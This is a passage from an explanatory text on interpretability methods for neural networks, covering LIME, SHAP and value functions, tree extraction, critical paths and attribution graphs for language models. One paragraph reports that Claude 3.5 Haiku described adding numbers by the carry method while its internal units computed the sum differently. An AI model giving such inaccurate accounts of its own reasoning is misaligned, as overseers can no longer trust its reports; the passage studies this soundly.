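| removed | kept | 1 | 0.75 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0.25 |

LIME's scores are thus (1/2, 1/2), which credit both inputs. But the surrogate predicts 1.25 for the application being explained, where the true output is 1. No weighted sum can reproduce a rule under which either input alone is enough. The scores also depend on how the copies are weighted. If a copy's weight halves with each input removed, both scores fall to 1/3. If distant copies have almost no weight, both scores approach zero, which is the score occlusion gives each input.

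LIME has nonetheless revealed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. As with Pomerleau's grass, the fault did not show up in the test score.

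Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME cannot work. If a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, so turning patches grey will not reveal the reason. If the output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result. For the loan model, this check would reveal the 1.25. Because LIME samples its copies at random, repeated runs can also give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions users against overlooking the uncertainty in fitting the surrogate.

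### Sharing credit over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who win a prize together should divide it. His method can be applied to a network by treating the features as players and adding them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it is added, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of adding the features.

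For the loan applicant at (1, 1), whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so income and savings each average 1/2 over the two possible orders. Integrated Gradients gave income 2/3 and savings 1/3 from the same baseline because it reflects income's larger weight along the path. The Shapley calculation uses only the four applicants whose inputs are each 0 or 1, and among them income and savings are interchangeable.

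With d features, and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains just one of the other two features, and 1/3 when S contains both. Deng and colleagues point out that occlusion is a weighted average of the same kind, with all the weight on the case where every other feature is present.

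The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy four axioms, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) set out in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the whole difference in output, as completeness requires of Integrated Gradients.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal scores.
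- **Dummy player.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity.** The condition is the same as for Integrated Gradients, applied to v.

Shapley values became popular in machine learning through SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all describe an output as a constant plus one score per feature. They proved that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores and the constant add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. LIME's surrogate for the loan model lacks the first property, since its total is 1.25. The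 proof assumes a definition of "missing", and each definition produces its own set of Shapley values.

Their method Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but replaces its weights. A mask that keeps s of d features gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of masks that keep s features. The weight is infinite when a mask keeps everything or nothing, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly in those two cases. With ten features, a mask that keeps one counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. For the loan model, Kernel SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2), and the surrogate correctly predicts 1 for the real application. It still predicts 1/2 instead of the true output of 1 for an applicant with only one of the two inputs.

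LIME and SHAP can also disagree because they make different comparisons. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a driver's probability of crashing. The Shapley values add up to the difference between this driver's probability and the average for everyone with a driving licence, while LIME's scores add up to the difference from the average for similar people.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Ten features have 1,024 sets and 20 have more than a million, and calculating v for a single set may take many runs of the network. Programs therefore estimate the values from randomly sampled orders or masks. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many sampled orders. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids the doubling and gives exact results. Deep SHAP is a faster method for neural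 networks that passes approximate Shapley values backward using DeepLIFT's rules, but Sarpong and Commey class it as an empirical heuristic for complex architectures.

### Importance over a whole dataset

People checking a model often want to know which features it relies on in general. Permutation importance measures this by shuffling one column of a table and recording how much the model's error rises. Shuffling the income column, for example, gives each applicant some other applicant's income. Suppose the loan model's four applicants are equally common and it decides correctly on all of them. After the incomes are shuffled, the model still approves everyone with savings, but it gets half of the others wrong, so the error rises from 0 to 25%. Shuffling the savings has the same effect.

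Another common method ranks features by the average size of their SHAP values over many inputs, ignoring the signs. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises some outputs and lowers others could appear unimportant. The average measures how much a feature changes the outputs, whether or not it makes them more accurate. If a network has memorised a column of random numbers during training, the column may have large SHAP values on new data even though shuffling it does not reduce accuracy. A method called SAGE calculates Shapley values for the model's predictive performance instead of its output.

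### What "absent" means

A network with two inputs needs a number for each, so every removal method has to replace the feature with something else, and the score measures the effect of that replacement. In a photograph, the replacement may be black, grey or an average of neighbouring pixels. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixels. In the loan model, setting income to 0 represents an applicant who earns nothing rather than one whose income is unknown.

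SHAP avoids a single baseline by averaging over many possible replacements. The value function, the rule that determines v(S), specifies where those replacements come from. An interventional (or marginal) value function keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and draws the rest from anyone in the data. A conditional (or observational) one draws the rest only from people who match the applicant on the features in S. The two give the same result if the features are independent but can differ greatly if they are correlated.

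Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that simply outputs its first input and ignores its second. Call the inputs income and savings again, and suppose that half of all applicants have (0, 0) and half have (1, 1). For an applicant at (1, 1), the calculation is:

| Known features | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
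|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| income | 1 | 1 |
| savings | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of savings** | **0** | **0.25** |

The conditional method gives savings half the credit, although the model never uses them, because anyone who knows the savings can infer the income. This does not violate Shapley's dummy axiom, which applies to the value function v rather than the model. Learning the savings changes the expected output under the conditional value function.

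### True to the model or to the data

The dispute goes back to SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional average, but this is hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent and calculates the interventional average instead. Aas and colleagues regarded this as a flaw that could make explanations very wrong, even for a linear model, and developed ways to estimate the conditional average.

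Janzing and colleagues replied that the shortcut was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish an applicant's real savings from the number someone types into the program. Real income and savings may influence each other, but changing the number in the savings field doesn't change the income field. To measure an input's effect on the output, one should therefore set that input by hand and let the others vary as they normally do.

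Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a loan decision, they recommend interventional scores, since applicants want to know what would change the model's prediction. They tested this on data from an online lender by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. But the test was bound to favour that ranking, because their model was linear in the log odds of default, and in a linear model a feature's interventional score is the change caused by setting it to its average.

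They support conditional scores with an example from biology. Using gene measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones because they also gave credit to genes the model had not picked. This would help a biologist looking for genes to test. The result is evidence that conditional scores reflect the data, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

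Chen and colleagues also see a use for assigning importance to features that a model does not receive. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional scores gave some importance to body mass index, which was not an input but is correlated with the inputs. An auditor could use the same method to find inputs that stand in for a forbidden feature, such as ethnicity, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can find them too.

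Interventional scores are better for describing what the model computes, since a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. They do not describe what would happen to a person whose circumstances changed. If a higher income would also lead someone to save more, its effect on the loan decision would come partly through savings. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that interventional scores leave out such indirect effects, and proposes a version that includes them. This version requires users to supply knowledge of what causes what in the world.

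### Inputs the network never met

Interventional scores have a serious weakness of their own, because replacing some features without regard to the others can produce an off-distribution input, such as a house with seven bedrooms and the floor area of a studio flat. Training does not ensure that the network's outputs for such inputs are sensible. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, says these outputs have "little practical relevance".

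The loan model shows how inputs that never occur can affect a score. Suppose every applicant has inputs (0, 0) or (1, 1), and compare the model with another network that differs only in giving 0 at (1, 0). The two networks give every real applicant the same output, but at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) for the loan model and (0, 1) for the other network. The scores reflect a real difference between the two functions, but only in how they treat applicants who do not exist. As of September 2026, recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

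For images, one remedy is to make the replacement look more natural. Blurring avoids the hard edges of a grey square, but Covert and colleagues note that it does not remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. A generative network can fill the gap with realistic pixels that fit the surroundings, but the scores then also depend on that network, which may put back what the user wanted to remove.

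Conditional averages avoid impossible combinations in principle, but they have to be estimated for every set of known features. Looking up matching people in the data works badly. If only one applicant has an income of exactly $41,237, the average output over matching applicants is that applicant's own output, and income seems to explain everything. Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), found conditional scores highly sensitive to such sparse data. To make the estimates, some researchers assume that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large networks already trained on tabular data. Errors in the estimates carry over into the scores. As of September 2026, the software packages shapr and xplainfi do not report confidence intervals with proven guarantees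 for their conditional importance scores.

Another option is to train a surrogate model to reproduce the network's outputs when some features are hidden. The surrogate learns to approximate the conditional average, which makes later explanations faster, but readers may mistake its errors for the network's behavior. A developer can also hide random features while training the network itself, so that it learns to treat a zero as a missing value. This does not help explain a network already in use. The most literal form of removal is to train a separate network for every set of features. Ten features would require 1,024 networks, including one that receives no features, and the scores would describe the whole collection instead of the single network that made the decision.

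## Turning a network into a decision tree

Importance scores show how much each input counted towards an output, but not the rule that produced it. A decision tree shows the rule as a flowchart of tests, such as "is income below 0.3?". Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. To explain a decision, a person reads off the tests along its path. If a program could rewrite a trained network as a tree, people could explain the network's decisions in the same way.

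Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, suggest giving up on understanding a network neuron by neuron, because the effect of one hidden neuron depends on what all the others in its layer are doing. They favor a decision tree, which makes each decision through a short sequence of tests applied directly to the input. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, adds that a saliency map can show whether a network used a sensible part of an image, but not the logic of its decision. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, built a prototype that derives trees from networks, with fields such as healthcare and finance in mind.

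### Learning a tree from the network's answers

An ordinary tree-learning program picks the test that best separates the classes, splits the training examples accordingly, and repeats this on each group. The groups shrink as the tree grows, so the program chooses the lower tests on very little evidence. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), introduced, avoids this by having a network label as many new examples as the program needs:

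1. Run the network on the training examples and use its answers as their labels.
2. Find the leaf where another test could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. If 40% of inputs reach a leaf and the tree disagrees with the network on 10% of those, the leaf scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.
3. Generate random inputs that would reach this leaf, until there are at least 1,000 examples to work with. Have the network label them, and choose the test that best separates its answers.
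4. Stop when nearly all the inputs at each leaf get the same answer, or when the tree has 15 tests.

A test in TREPAN can require that at least m of n conditions hold. For the four loan applicants whose inputs are each 0 or 1, the single test "at least one of income = 1, savings = 1" reproduces all of the loan model's decisions.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer and measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network gave the same answer. C4.5 is a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data.

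| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They were also small, with ten tests on protein-coding DNA, where C4.5 needed 155. But on promoters the tree and the network disagreed on one sequence in seven, and for those the tree explains an answer the network did not give. TREPAN also draws each feature's value separately when it generates inputs, so it may learn partly from the network's answers to off-distribution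 inputs, a weakness it shares with interventional Shapley values.

### Extracting rules layer by layer

TREPAN uses only the network's outputs, while Sato and Tsukimoto's CRED algorithm (2001) also uses its hidden neurons. CRED first learns a tree that predicts the network's output from the hidden neurons' activations. For each test in that tree, it learns another tree that predicts the test's result from the inputs. It then merges the two levels into rules about the inputs.

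In the loan model, the first tree needs only one test, because the model refuses a loan exactly when the hidden neuron's output is above 0.5. The second tree must express that condition in terms of income and savings. The boundary is the sloping line 2x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, which a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate with a staircase. The rule "refuse if income is below 0.125 and savings are below 0.25" agrees with the model on about 97% of applicants if they are spread evenly over all possible values. Adding tests would make the steps finer but would also make the tree longer.

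CRED handles only one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended it to deep networks by working backwards from the output, learning rules for each layer in terms of the one before. It did best on a network that determines whether an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs to learn from, DeepRED extracted rules that were right on all the others. A tree trained only on the network's outputs did no better than chance, so looking inside a network can reveal a rule that training on its outputs alone does not. However, the rule had 1,024 conditions when written in terms of the inputs.

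About 46% of DeepRED's runs ended early because they exceeded 24 hours or the memory limit. On a network that picks out the digit 1 among images of 784 pixels, only four of 21 runs succeeded, and DeepRED could not process this network without first discarding some of the pixels. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* presents ECLAIRE, a faster method meant for large networks and datasets. Another obstacle is finding rules that are both simple and accurate. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that a search for the best trade-off between the two often found no satisfactory rules for the internal layers. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that an algorithm can extract a tree efficiently if the network already encodes the tree's intermediate steps in a simple, linear form, which many networks may not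 do.

### A tree to use instead of the network

Frosst and Hinton changed the decision tree so that gradient descent could train it. In their soft decision tree, each test multiplies the whole input by a learned list of weights, adds a bias and turns the sum z into a probability of taking the right-hand branch, 1/(1 + e^(−βz)). A larger multiplier β pushes this probability closer to 0 or 1. Suppose a test on loan applicants has weights 2 and 1 and a bias of −0.5, and the right-hand branch means approval. An applicant with inputs (0.1, 0.1) has a sum of −0.2, so the probability of approval is 45% if β is 1 and 12% if β is 10. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The tree's prediction is the set held by the leaf that the input is most likely to reach, and the explanation is the list of tests on the path to that leaf.

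They trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities, which carry more information than labels. The probabilities can show, for instance, that a particular 3 looks rather like an 8. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a tree eight tests deep was right 94.45% of the time when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained on the mixture, compared with 99.21% for the network. On capital letters described by simple measurements, using the mixture raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, compared with 95.9% for the group of networks that supplied the probabilities.

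A person could understand some of the tests. The first test in a tree trained to predict the winner of Connect Four games separated games played at the edges of the board from those played in the centre. On MNIST, one of the last tests checked for the two strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8.

Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree in place of the network, not as a description of it, and write that the tree "works in a completely different way". When the tree is used this way, its explanation of its own answer is faithful. It would be a poor explanation of the networks it learned from, since the accuracy figures imply that the tree disagrees with them on at least 14.9% of the letters.

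### What agreement with the network proves

A tree such as TREPAN's is a global surrogate, meant to imitate the network everywhere, whereas LIME fits a surrogate near one input. People usually judge such a tree by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network, but a fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. If loan applicants are spread evenly over all possible values, the loan model approves 93.75% of them, so a tree with no tests that approves everyone has a fidelity of 93.75%. The same tree's fidelity is 75% on the four applicants whose inputs are each 0 or 1, and zero on refused applicants.

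*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore defines fidelity relative to a stated distribution of inputs. For models that output probabilities, it measures fidelity by the average squared difference between the surrogate's output and the network's, which anyone can calculate without access to the network's internals. Because this measure compares only outputs, it cannot show that a surrogate reaches its answers the way the network does. For example, the networks f₁ and f₂, which DeepLIFT scored differently, give the same output for every input but compute it by different steps.

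A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss what makes the network more accurate than simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found this in some simple surrogates fitted to networks that predict quantities. In several cases, the surrogate predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### The tree that equals the network

A ReLU network can also be converted exactly into a tree, without any training. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input. Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Aytekin's tree tests whether each neuron is on and has the resulting formula at each leaf. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, proved that every feedforward ReLU network has such a tree.

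The hidden neuron in the loan model is on when 1 − 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero, so its tree has a single test:

| Is 2x₁ + x₂ below 1? | Formula at the leaf |
|---|---|
| Yes | f = 2x₁ + x₂ |
| No | f = 1 |

The applicant at (0.1, 0.1) has a total of 0.3, so the answer is yes and f is 0.3. The applicant at (1, 1) has a total of 3, so f is 1. The two applicants end at different leaves, which is why the gradient is (2, 1) for the first and (0, 0) for the second. The tree gives an auditor the full path to the approval at (1, 1), but it does not show how much income and savings each contributed.

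In a deeper network, the later tests depend on the earlier answers. For example, the first two tests in f₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are "is x₁ above 1?" and "is x₂ above 0?". If both answers are yes, the last neuron receives x₁ − 1 − x₂, and the third test is whether this value is above 0. If only the first answer is yes, the last neuron receives x₁ − 1, which must be positive, so the third test is redundant. Only five of the eight combinations of answers can occur. The tree for f₁ starts with "is x₁ above 0?" instead, so exact conversion produces different trees for two networks that must get identical scores from Integrated Gradients.

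For a very small network, the tree can be informative. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, and five remained after he removed impossible and redundant branches. The boundaries between these five were at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, so the network had not learned that the curve is symmetrical. For every x above 1 it used the formula 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 32 at x = 10 instead of 100.

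### Why exactness does not make a tree readable

A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own leaf in the tree. Ten neurons allow 1,024 patterns, and 64 allow about 18 billion billion, which Aytekin admits is already intractable. In the other direction, Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so a network can be much more compact than the equivalent tree.

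Aytekin suggests also removing the leaves that no training example reaches, though the tree would then have no answer for some new inputs. Even then, the tree may have far too many leaves. In *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) recorded the on/off patterns of networks with 100 neurons per layer on 55,000 MNIST images. In the first hidden layer, nearly every image had its own pattern and would therefore have its own leaf in the exact tree. In the last layers of the deeper networks, only one or two patterns remained for each digit. Mouton and Davel therefore built a separate small tree for each layer, with tests on neurons rather than pixels.

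Explaining one decision requires only one path through the tree, which a program can find by running the network and noting which neurons are on. But each test on the path may involve every input. For 784-pixel images and a first layer of 100 neurons, the path starts with 100 tests, each comparing a weighted sum of up to 784 pixels with a threshold. The 78,400 weights in these tests are the first layer's weights rearranged, so the path is no easier to follow than the network.

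Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, made exact conversion faster and extended the theory to more kinds of network, but they accept that the trees may be too complex to understand and that image tasks may still be too large. They therefore summarise the tree as feature-importance scores, which they call the ground truth for the network, while noting that "importance" has more than one meaning. Smooth alternatives to ReLU are a further problem because they have no separate straight pieces. An exact tree would need infinitely many branches, and a finite one is again an approximation.

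### Networks with a tree inside

Developers can instead build a tree into the network. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the last layer of an image network, which normally scores every class at once, with a neural-backed decision tree. The last layer of a trained network has a list of weights for each class. The program groups classes with similar weights, pairs up the groups until one tree contains every class, and gives each branching point the average weights of the classes below it. It then trains the network further so that the branches work well.

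The tree multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the class with the highest product. Suppose the first test gives "vehicle" 55% and "animal" 45%, the vehicle branch is split evenly between car and truck, and the animal branch gives "cat" 90%. Car and truck each get 27.5% and cat gets 40.5%, so the tree predicts "cat" even though the first test favored "vehicle".

Converting the network to a tree loses little accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Wan and colleagues' best tree scored 76.60%, against 77.23% for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the tree did slightly better than the network, scoring 82.97% against 82.09%. The path is also faithful in a limited sense, because its tests determine the answer.

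The method's weakness is that its tests use features computed by the earlier layers, rather than pixels, and those layers are as opaque as before. Names such as "animal" come from WordNet, a database of nouns arranged by category. The program picks the narrowest category that covers all the classes below a branching point, regardless of what the test responds to. *SegNBDT* (2020), which extends the method to labelling the parts of a scene, therefore treats "Animal vs. Vehicle" as only a hypothesis about the rule. Wan and colleagues observe that networks may group birds with planes because both appear against the sky. A test labelled "animal" could likewise depend on grass, as Pomerleau's steering network did.

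The labels were checked with pictures of things the network had never been trained to recognise, such as turtles. The "animal or vehicle" test put 74.79% of these pictures on the correct side, compared with 66.08% for the original network's answers. The label is roughly right, but it fails for about a quarter of the new pictures.

Wan and colleagues also asked people to find the one misclassified image among three. Of 600 responses based on the tree's path, with the final step hidden, 237 were correct, compared with 87 of 600 based on saliency maps. Guessing would have given about 200. In another survey, people classified very blurred images using both models' predictions and explanations. They agreed with the tree 52% of the time, although it was right on only 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but it is stronger evidence for the plausibility of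 a path labelled "Animal, Mammal, Cat" than for the faithfulness of its labels.

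## Tracing the route through neurons and circuits

A neural-backed decision tree shows the last few tests in an image network but leaves the layers before them unexplained. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain those layers too. They look for circuits, which are groups of neurons or other internal parts that together carry out one piece of the computation, and trace how a particular input passes through them to the output.

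They mainly argue that different computations can give the same output, as those of the networks f₁ and f₂ do, so a faithful explanation has to describe the steps of the computation.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some internal units estimated the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Later units combined the two results to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This description was wrong, but the answer alone could not have shown that, because both methods give 95.

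How a network computes its output matters because computations that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree on new ones. For example, steering by the lane markings and steering by the grass beside the road give much the same result until the vehicle reaches a bridge, where there is no grass. A sceptic could reply that if two networks agree on every input, the difference between them cannot matter to anyone who is refused a loan, but nobody can test a large network on every input.

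### Critical paths in image networks

Yulong Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to find the route for a single photograph in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018). They attached a gate to the output of every filter in an image network. A gate multiplies that output by a number, so a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged and a gate of 0 switches it off. For each photograph, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the gates to make this total as small as possible:

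(difference between the gated network's class probabilities and the original's) + γ × (sum of all the gates)

The second term pushes gates towards zero, and the user sets its strength with γ. The filters whose gates stay above zero form the critical path. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from the path alone whether a photograph was genuine or adversarial, meaning slightly altered to make the network misclassify it. The classifier worked well, which shows that the paths contain useful information about what the network does with an image, but not that the network's original output came through those filters.

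In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Ashkan Khakzar and colleagues showed that it need not have. Pruning, which means removing neurons while preserving the output, changes what the remaining neurons receive. Some neurons in the pruned paths had been off when the full network processed the image. A small network with one input, x = 1, shows how this can happen:

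a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x), c = ReLU(a − b), d = ReLU(b), output = c + d

| Neurons kept | a | b | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b and d | removed | 1 | removed | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 1 | removed | 1 | removed | 1 |

In the full network, the whole output comes through b and d, because b cancels a and keeps c off. But a program that looks for the smallest group of neurons that preserves the output could equally choose a and c, since removing b turns c on and c then supplies the missing 1.

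Khakzar and colleagues therefore selected neurons by how much they contributed to the output in the full network. They estimated this either from the effect of removing a neuron or by applying the idea behind Integrated Gradients to neurons instead of pixels. They proved that a network restricted to the chosen neurons is linear in a small region around the input, and used the restricted network's gradient as a saliency map.

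*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), by Seongwoo Lim and colleagues, also works with selected neurons. The exact tree for a ReLU network gives one formula for each on/off pattern, which adds up the contributions of many routes. Each route runs from an input feature through one neuron per layer to the output. If every neuron on the route is on, it contributes the feature's value times all the weights along the way. For the loan applicant at (0.1, 0.1), the route from income contributes 0.1 × (−2) × (−1) = 0.2 and the route from savings contributes 0.1. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, every pixel has a million possible routes.

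Lim and colleagues compute the linear relation between input and output that passes through a subset of the hidden neurons. They can then split one explanation into several, such as separate explanations for different parts of an object. However, adding up routes has the same problem with saturation as the gradient, and assigns no importance to either income or savings for the approval at (1, 1).

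### Attribution graphs for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention layers move information from one position to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers sit between them, work on each position separately, and consist of neurons much like the hidden neuron in the loan model.

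Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for tracing this computation in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and tested it on an 18-layer model. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to the next token. They build it as follows:

1. **Build a replacement model.** They train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, to give the same outputs as those layers while using only a few of its units at a time. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. (Ameisen and colleagues call the units "features", but they are internal to the model, unlike input features.)
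2. **Add error terms.** For the chosen prompt, they measure how far the transcoder's outputs differ from those of the real MLP layers and add the difference back in. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.
3. **Freeze attention.** They fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at the values recorded from the original model. The effect of one unit on another's input then becomes a simple multiplication.
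4. **Draw the graph.** Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The strength of each arrow is the activation of the unit it starts from, times the weight of the connection.
5. **Prune it.** They delete nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output, whether directly or through other nodes.
6. **Check it by intervention.** They change some of the units' activations in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

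The freezing makes a unit's input a sum of separate contributions. Suppose a unit that makes "Austin" more likely as the next token has an input of 5. A "Texas" unit with an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.6 contributes 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. A unit that favours names of capitals might contribute 1.5, a "Dallas" unit 0.8 and the error terms the remaining 0.3.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach the correct answer, "Austin", through a memorised association between Dallas and Austin, or in two steps, by first identifying the state and then its capital. In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for naming a capital to activate units that favour "Austin". A weaker link ran directly from Dallas to "Austin", so the model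 seems to have used the memorised association as well as the two steps.

To check the Texas step, the researchers switched off the Texas units and put in units for California, which they had recorded from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Units for Georgia made it answer "Atlanta". Getting the particular answer predicted from the graph is much better evidence than a drop in the score for "Austin", which almost any damage to the model could cause. Some of the swaps, however, needed activations stronger than any in the original sentence, so they are weaker evidence of how the model normally works.

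Other groups can now repeat this kind of study on models whose weights are public. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* calculates the graphs and lets users change the units. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe versions for models including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, as well as a separate program from the research group EleutherAI.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those prompts. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

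Without its error terms, the replacement model is a fairly rough surrogate for the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the model with the largest transcoder picked the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Adding the error terms makes the output match exactly, but this would happen even with a bad transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The error terms also have no description, so when a large share of an output passes through them, the graph shows only where the unexplained part entered.

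The proponents argue that two networks can give the same output by different steps. If so, a transcoder trained to match the MLP layers' outputs may produce them by steps the original model never takes. Only the interventions can test for this, because they act on the original model.

Freezing attention leaves a more obvious gap, because the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the attention layers attended to "Dallas". This can be the crucial step, for example when attention picks out the correct option in a multiple-choice question. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention weights by interactions between units at the two positions and adds the results to the graphs.

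### Superposition and its critics

Attribution graphs rely on a transcoder because, for several years, most researchers thought individual neurons were too hard to read. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if the patterns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. When only concept 1 is present, the neurons have the values 1 and 0. A later neuron that detects concept 2 multiplies these values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results to get −0.5, which its ReLU correctly turns into 0.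 When concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the values are 0.5 and 0.87, and the neurons that detect these concepts each give about 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works as long as concepts rarely occur together, but it makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because all three concepts change the first neuron's value.

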